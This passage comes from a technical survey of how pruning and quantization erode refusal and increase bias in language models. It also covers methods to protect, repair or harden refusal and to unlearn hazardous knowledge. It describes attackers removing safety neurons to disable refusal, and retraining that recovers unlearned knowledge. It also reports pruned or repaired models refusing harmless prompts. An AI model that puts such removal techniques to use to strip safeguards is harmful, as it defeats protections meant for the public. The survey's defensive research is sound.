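Rath and Maliakkal use the term "Smart Pruning Paradox" for their finding that a pruning method that preserves language ability can do more hidden damage than one that obviously breaks the model. Random pruning pushed perplexity into the tens of thousands or higher, and the models then chose stereotyped answers about a third of the time, as expected from guessing.

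The paradox is less general than its name implies. With half the weights removed, Wanda barely changed the share of stereotyped answers in the other two models, leaving it at 6.5% for Gemma-2-9B and 14.4% for Phi-3.5-mini. Magnitude pruning raised Phi's share to about a third.

At 70% sparsity, Wanda affected all three models, but part of the change was guessing. Gemma's share of stereotyped answers rose fivefold, to 33.2%, which is chance level, and it chose "unknown" 33.7% of the time. Rath and Maliakkal report that 47 to 59% of the questions with no stereotyped answers in five runs before pruning had at least one afterwards. Five independent random guesses would include at least one stereotyped answer for 87% of questions (1 − (2/3)⁵), so we can't tell from this figure alone whether the models gained new stereotypes or lost ability.

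Researchers had already seen this kind of uneven damage in smaller networks. Rath and Maliakkal cite work by Hooker and colleagues, which found that pruning image classifiers affects some examples far more than others, with worse results for under-represented groups. Average accuracy hides this because those groups contribute few examples. For language models, *Does Compression Exacerbate Large Language Models' Social Bias?* found that the effect of pruning, quantization and distillation on demographic bias depended strongly on the model.

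### Quantization compared with pruning

Quantization usually does less damage to general ability, but its effect on safety varies. According to the summary in *Silent Alarm* (2026), a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness, and that compression could make refusal either weaker or stronger. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that the official 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, but its harmful compliance fell by 8.5 points when the prompt discouraged refusal.

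Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much worse results in six models with at most about 7 billion weights. In nine of the 45 quantized versions, refusal fell by at least 10 points while the quality of ordinary text fell by no more than 2. The drops in refusal ranged from 12 to 68 points, and the largest was in a Llama model with about a billion weights, whose text-quality score rose by 8.5. A second judge relabelled 11,470 replies and did not overturn any of the nine cases.

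Seven of the nine came from just 11 versions made with AWQ and GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. In von Rad and colleagues' larger models, GPTQ also reduced safety, but AWQ did much less harm. Small models may tolerate less error, although the two studies used different models, prompts and scores.

Average scores can miss changes in bias under quantization too. Hua, Lotfi and Chen, in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared individual responses from 50 quantized models. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. Responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change when the original model was uncertain about them.

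Some researchers expect quantization errors to build up smoothly, while pruning can cause sudden failures beyond some level of sparsity (*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, 2026). Elluru and colleagues' results loosely fit this pattern, but Kadadekar's don't, because models quantized to a similar number of bits by different methods ranged from almost no change in refusal to near collapse. The milder formats he tested, with roughly five or more bits per weight, changed refusal by less than 3 points in every model.

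## Pruning without losing safety, and repairing what was lost

A developer whose pruned model fails a safety test can prune the original again more carefully, or repair the pruned version. Researchers have also tried spreading refusal over more of the network before pruning, and some use pruning to make a model less harmful.

| Approach | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protect components during pruning | The rule that decides what to remove | Extra calibration text, and in one method extra work for every batch of prompts |
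| Repair the pruned model | The remaining weights, through recovery training | Example answers and a short training run |
| Train safety to survive removal | The full-size model, so that refusal depends on more of it | A training run before pruning |
| Prune what produces harm | The weights that support harmful replies | More refusals of harmless requests, and no gain in speed |

### Protecting components during pruning

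Searches for safety-critical weights find different weights depending on which harmful requests they use, so protecting one fixed list during pruning may miss some. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) proposes deciding what to protect while the model is running. Its method, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP), extends Probe Pruning, which chooses which input channels to skip for each batch of prompts. An input channel consists of all the weights in a matrix that multiply the same input.

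AAPP needs a record of how active each channel is on general web text, on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts. It then handles each batch in five steps:

1. Pick the most important tokens in the batch to make a small probe.
2. Run the probe a few layers ahead to see how active each channel is.
3. Compare this pattern of activity with the recorded patterns for harmful and harmless prompts.
4. Score the channels and drop the lowest. If the pattern looks harmful, first set aside the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, whatever their scores.
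5. Run the full prompts through the channels that are left.

The comparison in step 3 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is a channel's share of the activity now, q is its share in the recorded pattern, and the sum runs over all channels. The result is zero for identical patterns and grows as they differ. AAPP is meant to protect the extra channels when the batch is closer to the harmful pattern than to the harmless one. (The published formula seems to have this condition the wrong way round, but the description is clear.)

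At a pruning ratio of 0.3, a layer with 1,000 channels keeps 700. With the protection on, 300 of these are the channels most active on harmful prompts, and the other 400 are the highest-scoring of the rest. A channel can be active on harmful prompts even if refusal doesn't depend on it, so protecting some of the 300 probably doesn't help preserve refusal.

Patel and colleagues tested AAPP at this ratio on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that includes disguised harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of the time with AAPP, 38% with Probe Pruning and 32% with random pruning. For the other two models, they report only relative gains. Gemma-3-12B refused 13% more often with AAPP than with Probe Pruning, and 48% more often than with random pruning. The corresponding gains for Qwen2.5-14B are presumably the 37% and 61% that the paper lists under a second mention of Llama, apparently by mistake.

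Refusing more prompts is an improvement only if the model refuses the right ones. On Qwen, agreement with the unpruned model's decisions rose from 82.0% with Probe Pruning to 85.8% with AAPP, and the rate of wrongly accepted prompts fell from 16.9% to 9.2%. Llama also improved, although some of the figures differ between the paper's text and its table. Even with AAPP, both models were clearly less reliable than before pruning.

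AAPP saves computation but not memory, because the next batch may need channels that AAPP skipped for the current one. It also seems to assess each batch as a whole, so in the batches of 20 prompts that Patel and colleagues used, one harmful request among 19 harmless ones might not trigger the protection.

Another way to protect a behaviour is to change what the pruner tries to preserve. Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, did this for social bias. Like SparseGPT, Debias-SparseGPT tries to preserve each layer's output, but it calibrates on pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. If X₀ and X₁ are a layer's inputs for the two sentences and ΔX is the difference between them, the method looks for new weights Ŵ that

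minimise ½‖WX₀ − ŴX₀‖² + ½‖WX₁ − ŴX₁‖² + ‖WΔX − ŴΔX‖²

The first two terms keep the layer's output the same for each sentence. The last keeps the gap between the two outputs the same, so that pruning doesn't make the model treat the groups more differently than before. In SparseGPT's formulas, the only change is to the table of how the inputs vary together:

H = X₀X₀ᵀ + X₁X₁ᵀ + 2ΔXΔXᵀ

Suppose a neuron has two weights of equal size. Input A is 1 for both sentences, and input B is 1 for the sentence about women and 0 for the one about men. If we ignore how the inputs vary together, SparseGPT scores A's weight at 1 + 1 = 2 and B's at 1 + 0 = 1, so it removes B's weight. Debias-SparseGPT adds a term that is 0 for A and 2 for B. This raises B's score to 3, so the method removes A's weight instead. It keeps B's weight because removing it would change the gap between the neuron's outputs for the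 two sentences.

Proskurina and colleagues tested the method on nine models with BBQ and a similar set of questions, UnQover. The table shows how often three of the models, with a quarter of their weights removed, correctly responded that the text doesn't give the answer.

| Model and test | Unpruned | SparseGPT | Debias-SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UnQover | 30.1% | 35.6% | 60.5% |
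| Llama-3.1-8B, BBQ | 76.4% | 67.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, UnQover | 73.2% | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, BBQ | 86.3% | 85.4% | 86.6% |
| Vicuna-7B, UnQover | 17.4% | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| Vicuna-7B, BBQ | 41.6% | 37.0% | 37.9% |

General knowledge scores were about the same with either method, and the extra term adds little computation. The pruned Llama model did twice as well as the original on UnQover, which is impressive but hard to explain as preservation.

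The method failed at first under the stricter pattern that removes two of every four weights. Qwen scored 24.9% on UnQover, compared with 28.5% when pruned with SparseGPT. The calibration text contained only short stereotype sentences, with about 4,000 distinct tokens. Adding 256 ordinary conversations raised the score to 47.3%, compared with 42.5% for SparseGPT with the same addition. Both scores were still far below the unpruned model's 73.2%. A method that protects one behaviour therefore still needs broad calibration text.

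Debias-SparseGPT targets bias rather than refusal. In a smaller check, models pruned with it did not produce more unsafe replies than models pruned with SparseGPT. Applying the same formula to matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests could protect refusal more directly, but Proskurina and colleagues did not try this.

### Repairing refusal after pruning

Developers who have already pruned a model can use recovery training to restore its refusals. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* tests this on four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. Depth pruning had removed between an eighth and a quarter of their layers and lowered their refusal of unsafe prompts to 29–51%. It damaged mathematics and function calling, which lets a model use outside software, even more, leaving at most 7% of their original scores.

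The researchers then trained each pruned model on about a million tokens of example answers written by its unpruned version. The examples covered safety, four other skills and general instructions. They compared three ways of dividing the tokens: equally, in proportion to the damage to each skill, or according to a planner that ran 21 short trials and predicted which mixture would help most.

The study's combined safety score is the average of the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. The table shows why this score is misleading for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the combined score and the over-refusal rate.

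| Version of Qwen | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 97% | 51% | 73% |
| Recovery with equal shares (17% safety examples) | about 99% | 59% | 70% |
| Recovery in proportion to damage (probably about 5%) | about 68% | 9% | 80% |
| Recovery with the planner (no safety examples) | 50% | 6% | 72% |

The planner restored 99% of Qwen's original safety as measured by the combined score, because the drop in over-refusal almost exactly offset the weaker refusal of unsafe prompts. Measuring only over-refusal would overstate the repair's success, while measuring only refusal of unsafe prompts would hide how unhelpful the original model was. A model that refused everything, or nothing, would get a combined score of 50%.

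The planner's choice also shows why such an average is a risky training target. The planner's goal was to raise the scores, and Qwen's combined score could recover without any safety examples. A developer could avoid this by setting a minimum for refusal of unsafe prompts and a separate maximum for over-refusal.

Equal shares had the opposite problem, over-refusal. The unpruned Qwen wrote the examples, so the repaired model learned its habit of refusing harmless prompts too. Training for more than four times as long barely helped, and the model still refused 52% of harmless prompts. Better examples might restore refusal of harmful prompts without the over-refusal, but the study doesn't test this.

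SmolLM2-1.7B showed the same trade-off. With equal shares, it refused 75% of unsafe prompts and 21% of harmless ones. A modified planner lowered these rates to 43% and 8%.

Recovery training on this scale needs little computing power, and most of the Llama and Qwen runs fitted on laptop graphics chips with 8 GB of memory. But the evidence on safety is limited, because the researchers used 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts, counted refusals by searching for set phrases, and did not judge whether the other replies were harmful.

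### Training safety to survive removal

Repair has to be repeated after every round of pruning. Three recent methods instead train the full-size model so that it can still refuse after losing the neurons it originally relied on. Their developers were mainly thinking of people who download a model and deliberately remove its safety neurons. All three methods begin by searching for those neurons, and they differ in what happens next:

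- SafeNeuron (2026) freezes the neurons and continues safety training, so only the other weights can learn. Wei and colleagues froze weights to preserve existing refusals, whereas SafeNeuron does it to create additional ones.
- Mask2Shield switches off the neurons' outputs whenever it trains on a harmful request. All weights remain free to change.
- ABS-Align freezes the neurons and removes them in stages, starting with the most important. It puts them all back at the end.

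SafeNeuron leaves the original neurons active during training, so the model can still use them to refuse, and the other weights may have little left to learn. Mask2Shield and ABS-Align remove the neurons, which forces the rest of the network to produce the refusal.

Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, train on pairs of one harmful and one harmless request:

loss = 5 × (error on the refusal, neurons off) + 0.5 × (difference from the original model's answer, neurons on)

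The second part trains the model to keep answering harmless requests normally. Training used 600 pairs and usually took less than an hour on one GPU.

A fair test has to include a new search of the trained model, because its refusals may now depend on a different small set of neurons. Ying and colleagues did this with SafeNeuron's search method, removed the neurons it found and sent each model 313 harmful requests. The table shows how many harmful replies they got from seven of their ten models. The SafeNeuron figures come from its own paper.

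| Model | Original | SafeNeuron | Mask2Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 253 | 137 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 183 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 56 | 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 236 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 261 | 54 | 1 |
| Gemma-7B | 210 | 23 | 30 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 69 | 1 |

Mask2Shield did better on every model except Gemma, where it also lowered the score on GSM8K mathematics problems from 33% to 26%. Its advantage over SafeNeuron was small on the largest Qwen model.

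Switching off the right neurons during training seems to be essential. When Ying and colleagues trained three models without switching any off, the models gave 120 to 225 harmful replies after being pruned again. Switching off random neurons gave 103 to 217, and the full method gave 2 to 7. Without the second part of the loss, the models were just as hard to break, but 27 to 73 of 100 replies to mathematics problems contained refusal phrases, compared with none under the full method. Testing on mathematics problems would catch a model that refuses almost everything, but not one that refuses harmless questions because they sound dangerous.

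In a separate test on Llama-3.2-1B trained with Mask2Shield, Ying and colleagues also checked whether the replies made sense. With the 2% of neurons most associated with safety removed, the model gave 11 harmful replies out of 313, and all 313 made sense. With 5% removed, it gave 18 harmful replies, but only 68% of all replies made sense. With 10% removed, none did. The results up to 2% are therefore the best evidence that refusal survived.

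With no neurons removed, Gemma-2-9B's score on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 rose unexpectedly from 0.006 before Mask2Shield training to 0.26 after it. This may be a scoring error, because the trained model gave almost no harmful replies by other measures.

In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) developed ABS-Align and tested how harmful an attacker could make the model's replies by removing more neurons. In each round, they searched for neurons to remove, then removed 1% of neurons. The table gives the average harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, of the most harmful reply to each prompt over all rounds so far.

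| Model | Original, 5 rounds | ABS-Align, 5 rounds | ABS-Align, 10 rounds | ABS-Align, 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Tripling the number of removed neurons helped the attacker only a little on Gemma and Llama-3.2-3B but roughly doubled the scores of the other two models. Some of the later rounds may add little because the model no longer writes sensible text, as happened with Mask2Shield.

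ABS-Align chose its neurons with this same search method, so a different method is a harder test. The protection held on Llama-3-8B, where that method's score fell from 0.84 to 0.03, but was much weaker on Qwen-3-4B (0.89 to 0.44) and Llama-3.2-3B (0.79 to 0.37).

Tests on Gemma support the gradual schedule. After five rounds, the same safety training left a score of 0.52 with no neurons removed and 0.50 with random neurons removed. Removing all the safety neurons at once left 0.38, while removing them in stages left 0.23. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko think a model that suddenly loses all its safety neurons is too damaged to relearn refusal easily.

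After the training, each of the four models refused at most 4% of 100 harmless prompts. This is encouraging, although the training data included 150 other prompts from the same set. With Deep Refusal, an earlier method, Llama-3-8B also resisted the removal of neurons quite well but refused 48% of the harmless prompts.

Neither Mask2Shield nor ABS-Align has shown that its models keep refusing after ordinary pruning to save memory or time. Spreading refusal over more neurons should help, but methods such as Wanda and whole-layer removal take away far more of the network than the tests in these two papers did.

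### Pruning what produces harm

Pruning can also target weights that help a model write harmful replies, with the aim of making the model safer rather than smaller.

The method in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* starts by collecting safe and unsafe replies from the model itself. It computes a Wanda score for each weight on both sets, counting only the tokens of the replies, and then divides one by the other:

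score = (Wanda score on unsafe replies) / (Wanda score on safe replies)

Both Wanda scores include the weight's size, which nearly cancels out in their ratio. The ratio therefore depends almost entirely on how active the weight's input is, so all weights in a matrix with the same input have about the same ratio.

The method removes the top 10% of weights in one matrix, rescores the model and continues until 3% of all weights are gone. The table shows the results of a slower version that compares several sequences of cuts. Usefulness is a score out of 10 for answers to ordinary questions.

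| Model | Unsafe replies | Over-refusal | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

The faster version took under eight minutes on Mistral-7B and needed no training. The slower one took 41 minutes, and more than four and a half hours on Mistral-Small. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* describes the loss of usefulness as minimal, which seems generous for a drop of about one point in ten and a doubling of over-refusal on Mistral-7B. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 56% to 93%, which suggests that much of the gain comes from making the model more inclined to refuse rather than removing its ability to cause harm.

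*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* separates these two explanations by disabling refusal as well. The researchers calculated each weight's SNIP score on harmful replies but kept its sign, so a negative score means that removing the weight should make the harmful reply less likely. They removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that mattered for ordinary instructions. Removing 0.0005 to 0.001% of all weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model, sharply reduced harmful replies. Removing random weights of similar size from the same places did not.

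Removing the weights found for one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. For example, removing weights located using only requests for malware reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The sets found for different harms overlapped substantially, but they shared almost nothing with the weights found for answering trivia questions.

Whether the benefit remained once refusal was disabled depended on how developers had trained the model:

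| Model | Did pruning still reduce harmful replies? |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes |
| OLMo-3-7B before preference training | Little or no separate effect |
| OLMo-3-7B from preference training onwards | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No separate effect |

Preference training teaches a model to favour better replies over worse ones, including safe replies over harmful ones. The researchers conclude that safety training gathers the ability to write harmful replies into a smaller, more separate set of weights. The OLMo results fit this conclusion well because they follow one model through its training, although the later versions had also received more training of every kind.

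The Mistral-7B-Instruct result is a reason for caution about *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, whose main experiments used Mistral models. If those models have no separate weights for harmful replies, pruning can make them safer only by making them refuse more, which would fit the rise in over-refusal. The safety gain could then disappear as soon as someone disables refusal.

Pruning made even the models that kept the benefit worse at following instructions and more likely to refuse harmless requests, including ordinary questions about money. The researchers present the method as a way to study models and say it isn't ready for use as a defence.

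### Later training, larger models and other harms

In the study of harmful replies, further training on ordinary instructions raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmfulness score to 0.30 without pruning, but only to 0.04 when the researchers had first pruned the weights behind those replies. The benefit was much smaller on Qwen2.5-32B (0.22 without pruning and 0.15 with it). Training on just 30 harmful examples largely restored the pruned model's ability to write harmful replies, so pruning had left much of the underlying knowledge in place.

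Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly leave harmful retraining out of their tests, and Ying and colleagues don't claim that Mask2Shield can resist it. Spreading refusal over more neurons may not help much if training can change all of them at once.

The largest model in any of these experiments had 32 billion weights, and the largest in the recovery study had 1.7 billion. None of the experiments covered mixture-of-experts models, for which SafeStart offers a partial remedy.

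The tests of refusal mostly used single requests with clearly harmful aims. A model can also become harmful in ways that refusal doesn't prevent. For example, training on narrow bad advice, such as risky financial tips, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In the study of harmful replies, pruning the weights chosen to stop those replies didn't prevent this spread to other subjects, but pruning a different set before the training reduced it.

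## Choosing a method to remove dangerous knowledge

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, whereas pruning the weights that produce harmful replies can leave much of that knowledge in place. Once a model is trained, developers can train the knowledge out or delete the parts that hold it. If they haven't trained the model yet, they can also confine the knowledge to removable parts or keep it out of the training data.

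### What to forget, what to keep, and who might recover it

Developers specify what to remove with a forget set, a sample of text containing the unwanted knowledge, and what to preserve with a retain set, a sample on which the model should behave as before. The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It uses four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and random guessing scores about 25%.

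The hardest part is often drawing the boundary between the forget set and the retain set. Making a vaccine and making a weapon both require virology, and a retain set of general web text does little to protect that knowledge. The wording of the forget set also matters. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) found that short sentences containing only the hazardous fact did much less damage to other abilities than wordier ones.

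The developer also has to decide whom the removal should stop. Someone who can only send prompts has far fewer options than someone who has the weights and can train the model further. Many people fine-tune downloaded models for ordinary purposes, which can restore removed knowledge by accident. Removing knowledge does little against someone who pastes the dangerous information into the prompt.

Some developers want a second version that keeps the knowledge, for example for a vetted biosecurity laboratory. They can keep a copy of the original model, but then they have two large models to fine-tune and run.

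### Training the knowledge out

The simplest methods use the model's loss on the forget set, L_forget, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each correct next token. Ordinary training lowers this loss. Gradient ascent raises it:

minimise −L_forget

*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) used gradient ascent to make models forget memorised text, and reported little or no decline in general ability in larger models. But gradient ascent works by raising the model's loss on that text, and the loss has no upper limit. If p is the probability the model gives to the next token of the text, the loss is 0.7 when p is a half, 6.9 when p is one in a thousand and 13.8 when p is one in a million. Training can therefore keep changing the weights long after the model has stopped predicting the text. Many of those weights also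 support ordinary language, so when the method fails, the model typically can no longer do any task.

Gradient difference adds the loss on the retain set:

minimise −L_forget + α × L_retain

The number α sets how much the retain set counts. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether models can forget facts about invented people, includes both methods and describes them as weak baselines. In gradient difference, the two terms push the same weights in opposite directions. Small changes in the settings can determine which term dominates, so the model may forget almost nothing or still break.

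Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push weaker as the model forgets. It adapts preference training, but *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) drops the better answer from each pair and keeps only the worse one, which here is the text to forget. If r is the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, the loss is

(2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

where β controls how quickly the push fades. Differentiating this gives the same update as gradient ascent, multiplied by

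2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and the multiplier are both 1. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. This prevents the runaway training that ruins models under gradient ascent, but NPO may leave much of the knowledge in place.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues proposed together with WMDP, changes the model's internal states instead of its output probabilities. If φ is the state at one chosen layer and φ₀ is the same state before unlearning, RMU minimises

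average of ‖φ − c·u‖² on the forget set + α × average of ‖φ − φ₀‖² on the retain set

Here u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far to push along it. The first term replaces the state for hazardous text with a meaningless one, and the second keeps the state for other text unchanged. RMU usually trains only a few layers, so the later layers keep their weights but get useless input when the text is hazardous. Any knowledge in those layers is still there, and RMU's typical failure is that further training makes it usable again.

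### Deleting neurons

The importance scores used for pruning can also show which neurons to delete. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, give each neuron the score

score = (importance on the forget set) / (importance on the retain set + ε)

where importance is the neuron's average absolute activation and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recompute the scores and repeat. Recomputing helps because other neurons can take over the work of deleted ones. The method needs no training, and every experiment ran on a single consumer graphics card.

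Pochinkov and Schoots used programming as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability. In Meta's OPT-6.7B, reducing next-token accuracy on code by about 35% also lowered accuracy on other text by 5%. Reducing it by about 80% lowered accuracy on other text by 20%, which is too much for most uses. Separating Python from other programming languages was harder than separating programming from general text, so the method works least well when the forget and retain sets are most alike.

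Deleting feed-forward neurons was usually more selective than deleting neurons in the attention heads. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the accuracy lost on code and on other text was 59.6 points with feed-forward neurons and 28.4 with attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, the two gaps were about equal.

### Leaving shared representations alone

Sondej and Yang think unlearning usually fails because it damages general concepts along with the dangerous facts. Further training on related text repairs those concepts, and the facts become usable again.

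The damage comes from how training computes its updates. For one token, the change to a weight matrix is proportional to

gradient × activationᵀ

where the activation is the matrix's input and the gradient says how its output should change. Texts that produce similar activations and gradients get similar updates. Judging by this similarity, unlearning that Paris is the capital of France would also weaken the model's recall that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly.

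Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes the shared part before computing the update. It assumes that whatever is common across the forget texts is general, and finds it by taking the mean activation and the main directions in which activations vary (their principal components). If m is the direction of the mean and p₁, p₂ and so on are the main directions, all of length 1, then

a′ = a − (a·m)m

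a_pure = a′ − Σ (a′·pᵢ)pᵢ

Sondej and Yang remove 24 such directions from the activations and, in the same way, 36 from the gradients.

In a made-up example, the France sentence has the activation (5, 2, 0) and the Spain sentence has (5, 0, 2), where the 5 means the sentence is about a capital city. An update computed from the France sentence affects each sentence in proportion to the dot product of its activation with the France activation. That product is 29 for France and 25 for Spain, so the update affects the Spain sentence 86% as much as the France sentence. Without the shared 5, the products are 4 and 0, and the update doesn't affect the Spain sentence.

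Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B, stopping the unlearning as soon as the loss on ordinary text rose by 0.1%. They then retrained the model on 80% of the hazardous facts and tested it on the other 20%. The best older method was Circuit Breakers, which trains the model's internal states on hazardous text away from their original directions. After retraining, CIR still lowered accuracy on the biology questions 80 times as much as Circuit Breakers, even though Circuit Breakers was allowed to do 30 times as much damage to the model's performance on ordinary text.

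The 80-fold figure is less impressive than it sounds. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the older method must have lowered it by at most 1.25 points, and almost any real reduction would look large by comparison.

The test was also narrow, since the final comparison used 112 biology questions and the forget set had three sentences for each. CIR took under three seconds of GPU time per fact, so computing power wouldn't prevent it from removing many more. The main obstacle is writing the sentences, which would take experts a lot of work and produce a collection that is dangerous to publish. The experts may also need to write them in several languages, because unlearning the fact about Paris in English had only a weak effect in Russian and Portuguese.

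### REX and older methods on the same model

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, compared nine older methods with their own, REX, which moves hazardous knowledge into new experts and then removes them. One of their models was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 256 experts in each layer, of which 8 process each token. For hazardous biology, REX works as follows:

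1. In each layer, find the 8 experts that the router selects much more often on hazardous biology text than on general text. Add a copy of each, and halve the strength of the originals.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can't change the original experts, and general text can't use or change the new ones. Two extra losses train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep other text away from them.
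3. Remove the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to the experts that remain.
4. Put the new experts back, fine-tune the whole model for ordinary use, and remove them again before release.

In the Qwen3.5 biology run, the new experts' own weights stayed fixed during step 2, so these copies kept the knowledge while the originals lost it. Describing this as "moving" the knowledge is therefore imprecise.

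The table shows Qwen3.5's scores in percent. The last column gives the WMDP biology score after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions without life-science material.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | GSM8K | WMDP biology after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 82.4 | 85.8 | 84.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Gradient difference | 81.0 | 81.2 | 74.7 | 82.2 |
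| NPO | 76.4 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 76.0 |
| RMU | 44.1 | 82.4 | 84.7 | 78.3 |
| REX | 32.4 | 77.2 | 83.3 | 42.8 |

Gradient ascent has the best WMDP score, but only because the model is guessing at everything. Jin and colleagues used the last checkpoint of each biology run, which disadvantages a method that gets worse the longer it runs. For cybersecurity, they kept each older method's best checkpoint. Gradient ascent then left MMLU at 74.4% and gradient difference left it at 78.6%, but both still reduced GSM8K to zero, a loss of general ability that testing on MMLU alone would have missed.

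Because guessing gives 25%, a fairer measure of removal is

share removed = (original score − new score) / (original score − 25)

By this measure, RMU removed 67% of the knowledge and REX 87%. After fine-tuning, the shares were 8% and 69%.

Jin and colleagues also tested parts of REX separately, and the results are important for anyone who plans to release weights:

| Procedure | WMDP biology | After fine-tuning |
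|---|---|---|
| RMU cleanup only | 41.6 | 78.8 |
| New experts removed, then cleanup | 32.4 | 63.0 |
| The same, with the new experts put back for fine-tuning and removed afterwards | 32.4 | 42.8 |

REX gets its 42.8% only when the developer fine-tunes the model with the new experts in place, then removes them along with much of what fine-tuning restored. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the 63.0% in the middle row better reflects what happens when users fine-tune it. Training on biology would probably restore more. Even so, 63.0% is well below the 78.8% for cleanup alone.

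REX lowered the MMLU score by 5 points, while RMU didn't lower it. Most of the loss was in ten biology and health subjects. On Intern-S2, another of the models, accuracy in these subjects was 68.2% with REX and 85.8% with the RMU cleanup alone, while accuracy in the other subjects differed by only a point. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that REX removes knowledge that RMU only hides. But the lost accuracy is a serious drawback for a developer whose retain set includes ordinary medicine.

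The older methods also did better in some other tests. RMU and gradient difference both scored below REX on Gemma 4's biology questions before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, REX had the lowest WMDP score on all three models in both subjects, but its biology score on Intern-S2 rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

### Training a model with removable parts

REX has to separate knowledge that is already spread through the network. Developers who plan for removal before training can control where the knowledge goes. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by masking gradients to limit which parts of the network each piece of training text can change.

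Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved on this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with selective gradient masking. They reserve a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons for the unwanted knowledge, and treat three kinds of training text differently:

- Text labelled as unwanted runs through the whole network but changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
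- Unlabelled text trains everything in the normal way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The main advantage of reserving weights for a subject is that the method tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved weights start to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes them too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to keep Spanish out of a small bilingual model. The model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but after removal its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%.

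A more realistic test used selective gradient masking to train a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and remove its knowledge of biology. The model was then fine-tuned on a mixture that was half biology, until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. This took 350 steps, the same as for a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 50 steps. Selective gradient masking also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than leaving those articles out did, but it made training about 5 to 6% less efficient.

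GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) extends the idea to several kinds of knowledge, each with its own switch. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic. Each feed-forward block gets one small extra module per subject, and its output is

output = core + m₁ × module₁ + m₂ × module₂ + …

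where each m is 1 or 0. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

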